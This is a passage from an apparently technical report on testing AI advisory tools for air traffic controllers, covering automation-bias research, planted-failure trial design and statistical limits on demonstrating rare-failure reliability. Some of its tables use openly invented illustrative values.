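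Suppose the developers then make the display more persuasive, and a similar group accepts 152 of the 160 right pieces of advice and 22 of the 40 wrong ones. The share of appropriate responses rises from 84% to 85%, but over-reliance rises from 40% to 55%. Sensitivity is almost unchanged at 1.52, while bias moves to −0.89. The controllers are no better at telling right advice from wrong. They accept more of both, which raises the share of appropriate responses because four-fifths of the advice is right.

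In a small trial, a controller may reject all five wrong pieces of advice. F is then zero and its z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a response to each cell before calculating these measures. Researchers also need a rule for scoring advice that the operator adjusts, as controllers often did in MAHALO, because a 5-degree change to an advised turn may be a matter of taste or may prevent a loss of separation.

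An operator who accepts wrong advice might have made the same error alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes a design that can show whether the advice caused the error. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. The researchers observed each person's decisions before and after the advice, some of which was inaccurate, so they could count changes from a right answer to a wrong one. The drawback for a trial is that people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to mislead than a controller who sees the advice first.

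### The early experiments on automation bias

Skitka's students made both omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the automation has not flagged it, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested for both with pilots used to modern electronic cockpits, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Regardless of that attempt, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers made this comparison only afterwards, so more careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

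Giving a single controller a colleague may be less of a safeguard than one would hope. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked with the aid either alone or in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of less than about half a standard deviation, and the "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to do. Still, Skitka reports that automation bias persisted among two-pilot crews in a related NASA study.

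Telling students that they must check every instruction did not measurably help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. That makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but nothing reminds them to look for an unannounced event.

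*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) is the study closest to today's conflict tools. Experienced controllers used a conflict aid in simulated "free flight", in which pilots take on some responsibility for decisions. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment, where the aid was inaccurate, controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without the aid than with it. The first experiment alone would not have revealed this problem.

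In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency, meaning watching the automation too little, occurs when people have several tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice. Recruiting experienced controllers for a trial will therefore not remove the problem, and simplifying the task may hide it. The MAHALO researchers did not plant any bad advice, but if they had, controllers would probably have caught more of it in the simplified simulator than in a busy sector.

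Onnasch and colleagues (2014) analysed 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation normally does more of the job. More automation was associated with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The pattern was stronger in experiments where one version only helped people analyse the situation and another also chose an action, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90.

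An advisory tool that recommends a turn falls on the riskier side of that line, unlike one that only highlights the conflict. A developer could test this directly by making both versions miss the same conflict. But the −0.90 comes from at most six experiments, and only nine of the 18 measured performance after a breakdown. Wrong advice is also harder to notice than a breakdown, because a bad suggestion looks like a good one, while people usually know when a tool has stopped working.

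The method was coarse too. The researchers ranked conditions by whether differences were statistically significant, so small experiments often counted as showing no effect. They recorded no effect for Metzger and Parasuraman, who had reported both a benefit and a drawback. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex work at all, because the behaviour of complex systems is essentially unpredictable. Their objection is a good reason not to apply a percentage from a student experiment to a control room, and it also supports testing each tool with its own operators on realistic traffic.

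### The first failure

After the first planted failure, participants know the tool can fail in this trial and start looking for the next failure. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, estimated how much this matters for off-nominal events, meaning events outside routine operation. They pooled results from 25 cockpit studies in fairly realistic simulators, with surprises such as an aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on.

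| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first surprise | Missed when it came after another |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots were about twice as likely to miss the first surprise outside the window as a later one. Part of this gap may come from the displays, because studies of first surprises more often used a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the flight path as a tunnel and keeps pilots looking down. Pilots missed 55% of first surprises outside with this display and 33% without it. For events inside the cockpit, Wickens and colleagues found no difference between first and later surprises. They had expected one, and suspect that other differences between the studies hid it. The comparison between outside and inside events is even less certain, because the team's two versions of the work disagree. *Predicting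 Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, the conference version, reports that pilots missed far more events outside than inside, while the journal version reports slightly more misses inside.

Pilots missed about a third of the events, though most of these had nothing to do with wrong advice. If controllers miss 40% of planted failures in a trial, the tool may be responsible for only a few of the misses or for nearly all of them. Finding out requires a baseline in which controllers face the same events without the tool. In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid missed just 3%, so the aid was responsible for nearly all the misses.

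How pilots handle emergencies they expect is also a poor guide to how they handle unexpected ones. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they regularly practise. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Telling participants that the tool may fail in a particular run therefore makes a trial more like a training exercise than a failure in service.

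Each participant therefore provides roughly one clean observation, however many failures the researchers plant, so researchers have to compare different people with and without the tool. To detect a difference as large as that between 50% and 23% with 80% power, they would need about 46 people in each group, or 92 in total. None of the trials of controller or pilot tools described earlier had close to that many participants.

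Later planted failures are still useful, but researchers should report them separately. They show how well operators catch bad advice once they are on guard, which is probably close to the best they can do. If half the operators still accept a dangerous turn at the fourth planted failure, the developers have a serious problem.

### How a trial differs from months of service

People may treat advice differently in a trial for reasons besides surprise. The table gives the likely direction of each bias. "Too safe" means the trial underestimates how often operators will miss failures in service.

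| Difference from service | Likely effect on behaviour | Trial makes the tool look |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are more frequent | Operators check more and accept less | Too safe, but less useful |
| Operators know that someone is watching | They check more | Too safe |
| No lives are at stake | They check less | Too dangerous |
| Operators have had little time to grow used to good advice | They check more | Too safe |
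| Operators have had little time to learn the tool's weak spots | They check the wrong things | Too dangerous |
| Operators still have all their manual skills | They recover better from a failure | Too safe |

A realistic failure rate is hard to reproduce in a trial. Skitka's aid failed at 12 events in 100, and a trial with 40 pieces of advice per person can't go below one failure in 40 if every participant is to see one. A tool in service might be wrong once in 1,000 times. The students in Skitka's first experiment estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still missed many of the events it didn't announce. Controllers who have seen hundreds of good suggestions in a row may do worse. Frequent failures can also lead operators to reject the tool, and the trial will then understate its benefits.

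The effect of being watched is less certain. The accountability that Mosier and colleagues imposed on pilots made no significant difference, although it is reasonable to expect people to be more careful when researchers are recording them. Knowing that a mistake can't hurt anyone makes people less careful. The two effects may partly cancel out, but there is no guarantee that they do.

Experience with a tool can also make its errors easier or harder to catch. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers' existing tools are not completely dependable, but the work is safe because controllers have learned where each tool can be trusted, through daily use and talking to colleagues. A controller with two hours' practice on a new tool has none of this knowledge and may accept advice that an experienced user would distrust at once. But experience teaches people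 about errors they meet often. It may do little to prepare them for an error that appears once a year, and the months of good advice in between can make that error harder to catch.

Skills fade too slowly for an ordinary trial to detect the loss. Participants learned their job without the tool and can usually fall back on what they know. After a year of accepting suggested turns, they may be slower to work out a turn themselves, and trainees who start with the tool may never learn to work well without it.

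Operators may lose some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand held up fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If controllers are similar, the skills most at risk are the ones they need to judge whether advice is wrong.

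### Recent experiments and the effect of explanations

Some recent aviation trials have included unplanned wrong advice. For example, SafeTeam's assistant missed most of the unstable approaches. Zhang and colleagues' Hamburg scenario was closer to a deliberate test, because the tool's recommendation did not account for other diverted flights.

A November 2026 experiment outside aviation, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gives a reason to doubt that explanations will help people catch wrong advice, which developers often hope they will. Participants made decisions with advice from an AI that used several types of input and was right three times out of four. Some saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw what each type of input suggested, an explanation, or both.

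| | Overall recommendation only | With separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

In the invented data above, the richer display improved the overall score, but people rejected less of the wrong advice. The acceptance rates give a sensitivity of about 0.31 for the simple display and 0.38 for the richer one, both poor, while the bias moved from −0.31 to −0.56. People mostly became more willing to agree. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75%, better than either group. If half of the advice had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the overall scores would have been almost equal, at 55.8% and 56.4%.

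A controller can check the advice against their own expertise and a radar picture, so an explanation may be more useful in a control room than in this experiment. Its content probably matters more than its length. An explanation that argues for the advice gives people more reasons to accept it, even when the advice is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which "counter-explanations", which give reasons why the AI might be wrong, reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. It proposes showing counter-explanations only when a user's trust is high, in the hope of avoiding a matching rise in under-reliance.

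A counter-explanation for a conflict tool might read "assumes the second aircraft keeps climbing at 2,000 feet per minute", and the controller may know that the aircraft won't. But a warning that appears with every suggestion could soon become as easy to ignore as Skitka's "Verify". Researchers should test such messages over many runs, planting some failures that the message would help to expose and some that it would not.

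### Making the test harder to see through

Researchers should conceal when failures will happen without claiming that there won't be any. They can tell participants what operators would learn about the tool in training, including that it sometimes makes mistakes. An assurance like MUFASA's, that the advice would always solve the conflict, would ruin a test of vigilance by making participants less vigilant than they would be in service, and telling them that the trial contains planted failures would ruin it by making them more vigilant.

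Planted failures get harder to conceal each time they are used. Controllers at the same centre talk to each other, so researchers need to ask early participants not to discuss the failures until everyone has finished, or test people from several centres. If a provider plants failures in one trial, controllers will also expect them in the next. Since there are few licensed controllers, developers should save concealed failures for a version of the tool that they seriously intend to put into service.

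In longer trials, researchers can wait until participants are used to the tool before introducing wrong advice. The controllers in the JARVIS trial each worked for three days. If a trial of that length gave each controller 240 pieces of advice, a single wrong one near the end would make the failure rate about 0.4%. That is still higher than many tools' rates in service, but much lower than 12%. Each controller's three days would yield only one clean observation of a response to wrong advice, but also plenty of data on routine performance. Three days is far too short to show any loss of skill.

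Testing varied failures matters because operators catch different errors in different ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, lists several ways a controller's AI tool can fail. The tool may receive incorrect data, predict a flight path wrongly, solve one conflict while creating another, or lack information the controller has. A controller can catch a newly created conflict by looking along the advised path, but has to scan the rest of the sector to find a conflict the tool has missed. A high score on catching new conflicts is therefore weak evidence that controllers will find the ones the tool misses.

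Researchers can rotate the order of the failures so that each type comes first for an equal number of people. With 24 controllers and three types of failure, they would get eight observations of each type from controllers who had not yet seen a failure in the trial. Eight is too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, but enough to detect a type that most people miss.

Researchers can learn from a debriefing why someone accepted bad advice, which they can't learn from the simulator's log. The controller may not have looked at the other aircraft, or may have seen it but trusted the tool's advice over their own judgment. The first problem calls for a different display and the second for different training. Before revealing the planted failure, researchers should ask open questions, such as whether anything about the tool was surprising. They should also check the answers against eye-tracking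 data, since the pilots tested by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" expected cues that were never there.

After the trial, researchers owe participants a full account of the deception and should confirm that their employers will not see individual results. A controller who fears losing their licence may not volunteer for another trial, and will behave differently if they do.

Only repeated tests after launch can measure long-term adaptation. A provider could plant one failure in each controller's simulator training six months after the tool enters service and another a year later, using a different type of failure each time. It could also test the same controllers without the tool and compare their scores with those from before the launch. Some controllers should stay on the old equipment for as long as is practical, because without that comparison the provider couldn't tell whether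 a decline came from using the tool or from changes in traffic, staffing or the simulator.

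## What a trial can say about rare failures

Even if a trial has no loss of separation and no one misses a planted failure, the true rate of dangerous failures could still be fairly high. A short calculation shows how high.

### The rule of three

If dangerous events happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−rT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

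exp(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 / T.

If events occur independently at a constant rate and a trial records none in T hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3 / T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if eight controllers each work 18 hours without an event, T is 144 hours and the limit is about 0.02 events per hour, or one every 48 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that. A single event would raise the limit to about 4.7 / T, or 0.033 per hour.

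To show that an event rate is below an illustrative target of one in ten million hours, researchers would need about 30 million hours without an event. That is roughly 208,000 trials of this size, or more than 400 years of continuous work by all eight controllers.

The trial is still too small to show that failures are rare, even when its size is measured in flight hours. With 15 aircraft in the sector at a time, it covers 2,160 flight hours, which gives an upper limit of about 1,400 events per million flight hours. Even for losses of separation, that is seven times the top of the scale on EASA's chart of European rates.

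### Aviation's numerical targets

The best-known target for airliner equipment is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an FAA circular for this figure and notes that it excludes software faults. The circular's newer version, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour.

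According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the general aim is less than one accident per ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, which gives the target of less than one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

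*Data-driven mid-air collision risk modelling using extreme-value theory* (Figuet, Monstein and colleagues, 2023) gives 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour as a typical limit for mid-air collisions in en-route airspace. Near airports, the usual limit is 10⁻⁸ per movement (an arrival or departure). One collision counts as two fatal accidents because it involves two aircraft, so the limits allow five collisions per billion flight hours or movements.

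| Target | Limit | Event-free exposure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents from all aircraft systems | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours |
| One catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation | 3 billion hours |
| En-route collisions | 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 600 million flight hours |
| Collisions near airports | 5 × 10⁻⁹ per movement | 600 million movements |

Authorities can compare estimated risks with these targets without waiting for collisions. For example, the *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026), presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, estimates that the overall collision risk in the Middle East's reduced-vertical-separation airspace is well below the target.

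None of these figures applies directly to an advisory tool, because bad advice normally causes an accident only if the operator accepts it and other defences also fail. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that an alarm's effect on safety depends on its display and the operators' training, as well as on how often it misses a danger or sounds needlessly. Developers therefore have to derive the tool's target from an analysis of the whole operation.

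### When every operator catches the failure

The same reasoning applies to planted failures. If each operator has a probability p of missing one, the chance that all n operators catch it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the miss rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 34 operators, about as many as took part in MAHALO, each face one planted failure and all catch it, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still 8.4%, or about one in 12. If one of the 34 misses the failure, the limit rises to about 13%. With only eight operators, all of whom catch it, the limit is 31%.

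Bringing the upper limit on the miss rate down to 1% would require 299 operators with no misses, and 0.1% would require almost 3,000. Planting nine failures for each of the 34 operators would not substitute for testing more people, because only each operator's first response is unaffected by earlier planted failures.

These limits are still useful. If developers had feared that half of operators would accept a certain kind of bad advice, a trial in which operators caught it all 34 times would be very reassuring. But the result applies only to that kind of failure, at the difficulty the researchers chose.

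### Why the true uncertainty is larger

The rule of three treats 144 hours from eight people like one hour from each of 144 people. Suppose 10% of controllers develop a habit of accepting advice without looking at the other aircraft, and all the dangerous events come from them. A trial of eight controllers has a 43% chance of including nobody with this habit. Adding hours with the same eight people would keep lowering the calculated limit without changing that chance.

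The limit also applies only to the mix of traffic in the trial. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, because the same software can be much more reliable in one environment than in another. Researchers rarely choose scenarios that way. They may leave out storms to keep the conditions comparable, which will probably make the trial's failure rate too low. They may also add conflicts to collect more data, which will probably make the rate too high, and the two errors need not cancel out.

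Developers often change the software after a trial, sometimes because of what they learned from it. A fix usually helps, but it can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Strictly speaking, the event-free hours count only for the old version. This is a particular problem for a learned model, because retraining it to correct one kind of advice may change its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect.

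Poor records add further uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when needed. Salako and Muhammad find that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. In one of their illustrations, a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of each type. If a conflict tool's log gave only the total, the four errors might all be needless warnings or all be missed conflicts.

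Even classifying an error can be difficult. If a controller rejects an advised turn, nobody sees what the turn would have caused. Researchers can simulate the outcome, but the result then depends on how the simulated pilots and aircraft behave.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that should have a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

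Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether testers could extrapolate from how software improves as programmers remove faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of fault removal. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

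Testing faster than real time helps only if a system normally receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that takes one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it could be tested on enough inputs in 16 days. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip. An advisory tool that gives advice a few times an hour might suit accelerated testing, but the controller who has to respond to it cannot work thousands of times faster.

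Developers might instead hope to combine several imperfect safeguards. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder for everyone. A tool and its user could also fail together, since a conflict between several climbing aircraft may confuse both.

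Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing and then asked whether other evidence, such as a good development process, could make up for the limits of testing. Suppose a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all five of its attempts. Assessors who started with no other information should give the next attempt a 6/7, or 86%, chance of success, which is encouraging but far from near-certain.

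The testing calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, the test inputs resemble those in service, the software stays the same and testers recognise every failure. The task is generally harder when these assumptions don't hold. Butler and Finelli note, for example, that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing. The calculations also assume that assessors cannot rule out most faults by other means, such as formal proof. A proof could greatly strengthen the case for a small, well-understood component. But the proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may omit something important about pilots, controllers or weather.

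Neither paper rules out moderate claims. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather. Cheaper computing had by then made very long simulated tests possible, but these left more doubt about whether the test set-up was right and could detect a wrong answer.

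Littlewood and Strigini consider it useful for whoever decides whether to accept a system's risk to know if a calculation shows only limited grounds for confidence before the system enters service. They disagree both with engineers who think it is pointless to attach probabilities to design faults and with those who cite the infeasibility argument to defend certifying software without such probabilities.

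One practical response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needs other safety mechanisms. The same principle could apply to an advisory tool if controllers could safely keep aircraft apart without it.

### Making dangerous situations more common

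Researchers can fill a trial with situations that are rare in service and then correct for how rare they are. Suppose a storm blocks the obvious solution to a three-aircraft conflict once in 1,000 hours of service, and the trial includes two such conflicts an hour, or 288 in 144 hours. If controllers resolve them all safely, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% per conflict, which corresponds to one failure of this kind in about 96,000 hours of service. That limit is 2,000 times lower than the one from 144 ordinary hours, but still about 100 times higher than the illustrative target.

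A more general version, importance sampling, uses many kinds of scenario. Researchers use a known rule to select dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in service, then weight each result to correct for this. A scenario that is 50 times as common in the trial as in service gets a weight of 1/50.

Both methods require knowing how often the situation occurs in service. If such conflicts happen every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, the true upper limit on the failure rate is ten times higher. Both also assume that controllers behave as they would if the situation were rare, which they probably won't by the twentieth storm. If only each person's first encounter counts, the trial has eight observations instead of 288, and the limit rises to about one failure in 3,200 hours.

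*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, argues for clearer rules on when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk and what to claim about a simulator's realism. These issues matter just as much in trials with controllers. A team that stops testing as soon as it has a long enough run without failures will make its tool look safer than it is.

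An advisory tool that copes with a hard scenario may still fail in an easier one. Engineers can often load a bridge beyond its normal limit and infer that it will hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this inference doesn't work for software, which often fails on a particular combination of events rather than under the heaviest load. They therefore consider stress tests better for finding faults than for measuring reliability. For example, a conflict tool might handle 40 aircraft correctly but fail with three if two of them have similar call signs.

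### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory uses the most extreme events in a data set to estimate the chance of something worse. Hydrologists use it to estimate how likely floods higher than any on record are. Aviation researchers take the smallest distance between the aircraft in each encounter, keep only the distances below a threshold, and fit a curve to them. They then extend the curve to the distance at which the aircraft would collide.

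Figuet and colleagues applied this to Zurich Airport, where an aircraft that breaks off its landing on one runway can cross the path of a departure from another. They replayed each of 386 recorded go-arounds with each of 2,522 recorded departures, which gave 973,492 pairs. They treated each aircraft as a sphere 55 metres across, so a pair counted as a collision if the two came within 55 metres of each other. The closest pair passed 78 metres apart.

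In 73 pairs, the aircraft came within 940 metres. The fitted curve gives the chance of a collision in such a pair as (55/940)^(1/0.534), or about 0.5%, where 0.534 describes the shape of the tail. The rest is multiplication:

(73 / 973,492) × 0.0049 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per go-around.

Only 3.3 landings in 1,000 end in a go-around, so the estimate is 1.2 collisions per billion departures. The estimate assumes that an approaching aircraft is always 5 nautical miles from the runway when the departure begins, but the airport's rule requires at least 7.

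Figuet and colleagues also applied the rule of three to the simulations, which gave an upper limit of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per go-around, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ from the fitted curve. The extrapolation therefore lowered the limit by a factor of three, or saved about nine-tenths of the simulations needed to get the same limit by counting. The gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the factor of 200,000 between a 144-hour trial and the illustrative target.

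Even this gain is probably overstated, because the 973,492 pairs are not independent, with each go-around appearing in 2,522 of them. An unusual flight path that occurs in one go-around in 500 has a 46% chance of being absent from all 386 go-arounds, and re-pairing them cannot add it. The estimate is also sensitive to the curve's shape parameter. Across that parameter's 95% range, the chance of a collision in a close pair varies by a factor of about 13.

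The central assumption is that the process behind ordinary near misses also produces collisions. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this as requiring the process to be smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed. The assumption is questionable for air traffic control. Controllers deliberately keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart, so most close passes in a trial reflect how much margin they like to leave. A collision usually requires something else to go wrong, such as a missed conflict or a misheard clearance.

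The extrapolation would also be much longer than at Zurich. If the closest pass in a trial was 4 nautical miles, researchers would have to extend the curve to 0.03 miles. Figuet and colleagues warn against extrapolating too far beyond the data. *PRISMA* (2023) adds that the method needs a lot of data and ignores possible changes in drivers' behaviour. Ignoring such changes makes the method risky for evaluating a tool that may slow controllers' reactions.

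Unrealistic simulated behaviour can also spoil the estimate, as a road-traffic study shows. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used near misses in simulations of five Leeds junctions to predict crashes. Rule-based drivers with default settings moved too uniformly and gave predictions that were zero or statistically invalid. Drivers modelled by machine learning gave better predictions, and all five fell within the 95% range for the real crash rate when the researchers analysed each simulated hour separately and averaged the results.

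That test was fairly easy to pass because the ranges were wide. At a junction with one crash a year, any prediction from about 0.2 to 2.9 counted as correct. When the researchers combined the simulated hours before fitting the curve, only three of the five predictions passed, and the prediction for one junction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. Counting the simulated crashes directly was far worse, giving 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that actually had fewer than three. The model's training data contained many near misses but few if any crashes, so realistic near misses did not guarantee realistic crashes.

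### Starting with prior confidence

A Bayesian analysis combines a trial's results with what assessors believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini first consider assessors who know only that a system has run for T hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After 144 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 144 and a 9% chance of another 1,440.

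Stronger prior beliefs about a system's reliability lead to stronger conclusions after a test, but most of the confidence comes from the beliefs. In another of their examples, assessors want at least a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and they can test it for 1,000. One set of beliefs that reaches 50% after a failure-free test already gives the system a 46% chance before it, so the test adds only 4 percentage points.

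Prior beliefs that cover every possible failure rate are hard to justify. With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors can state only part of their beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering goal. The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal, g. The assessors want to claim that the rate is no higher than some less demanding limit, L. After T hours without a failure, the worst case is that a system that meets the goal only just meets it, while one that does not has a rate just above L. A much higher rate would probably have produced a failure already. The confidence in the claim is then

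θ exp(−gT) / [θ exp(−gT) + (1 − θ) exp(−LT)].

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A conventional analysis needs 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence in that claim. The conservative method needs 69 million if there is 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that prior confidence is 10%.

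The same formula shows that a small trial adds little support to a claim that dangerous events are extremely rare. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a tool causes no more than one dangerous event in a billion hours, and want to claim that it causes no more than one in ten million. After 144 hours without a dangerous event, their confidence in that claim rises to 90.0001%. To reach 95%, they would need about 7.5 million hours without one.

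The trial is much more informative about a modest claim. If assessors are 50% confident that the rate is at most one event in 1,000 hours, 144 hours without an event make them 94% confident that it is at most one in 50 hours. Developers could use such a result to decide whether a prototype is ready for a longer trial, but it would be far too weak to justify routine service.

The prior confidence is the assumption most likely to fail. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on evidence such as simulations or the verification of simple safety subsystems, but a learned tool with no such subsystem may have little to support a figure of 90%. Assessors also have to avoid counting the same trial twice. If developers are confident because an earlier analysis of the trial went well, using it again to update that confidence will overstate the evidence.

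An assessment described as "conservative" can also be less cautious than it sounds. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that beliefs that are cautious for one claim or statistical model may not be cautious for another. They also cite work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated, which suits a trial where a few people supply all the hours. But assessors still have to decide how strong the correlation might be, and eight people provide little information about that.

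### Failures nobody wrote into a scenario

Some failures are rare but foreseeable, such as a frozen radar feed, a badly wrong wind forecast or a crew turning the wrong way. Researchers can put these events into scenarios to measure how operators respond, and use operational records to estimate how often they happen. The estimates may be imprecise, but more participants and better records will improve them.

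A trial can also miss failures that nobody has anticipated. Suppose a software update at a neighbouring control centre causes the tool to misread the cleared level of any flight that changes destination in the air. If none of the trial's scenarios includes such a flight, the trial cannot reveal the fault. Repeating the scenarios for 144,000 hours instead of 144 would lower the rule-of-three limit from 0.02 to 0.00002 failures per hour, but would provide no information about this fault.

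Such faults can matter even if each is extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. If a tool had 1,000 faults like that, one of them would cause an error about every five years on average. With 100 copies in service, this would happen about every 18 days. Testers could remove every fault they found and still leave most of these in place.

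The danger is probably greater for new kinds of tool. Littlewood and Strigini write that the risk of unforeseen behaviour is commonly thought to grow with a design's novelty, but that there is no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A developer therefore cannot assume that an older conflict tool's safety record applies to a tool that uses a learned model, even if the two have the same display and give similar advice.

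If the traffic in a trial is a fair sample of the traffic in which the tool will be used, researchers can estimate what share of future unusual events will be of a kind they have not yet seen. A method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of unusual events that are the only one of their kind by the total number of unusual events in the sample. If a sample contains 60 unusual events and 12 are the only one of their kind, about 12/60, or 20%, of future unusual events will be of a kind not in the sample. The method does not work for scenarios that researchers wrote themselves, because the number of one-off events then depends on what they thought of.

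Varying the scenarios is therefore more useful than running the same ones for longer. With another 144 hours, a team would have a better chance of finding unexpected failures if it used scenarios written by outsiders, or recorded traffic from different centres and seasons, though it still would not find every one.

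## Combining trials with models, shadow running and operational records

A trial of a few dozen people cannot measure how often a tool will cause an accident, but it can estimate how often operators accept a particular kind of bad advice. Developers can calculate an accident rate by combining that estimate with estimates from sources that cover far more hours. The result depends on how accurate each estimate is and on whether the failures they describe tend to occur together.

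### A chain of probabilities

For accidents that begin with bad advice,

accident rate = rate of hazardous advice × chance that the operator follows it × chance that later barriers fail.

In en-route control, the later barriers include a colleague, the short-term conflict alert, the crews and their collision warning systems. The values below are invented.

| Link | Value | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
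| Hazardous advice | 1 per 1,000 hours | Fast-time simulation, shadow mode |
| The operator follows it | 1 in 10 | Trials with planted failures |
| Later barriers all fail | 1 in 10,000 | Models, operational records |
| Accidents | 1 per 100 million hours | The three values multiplied |

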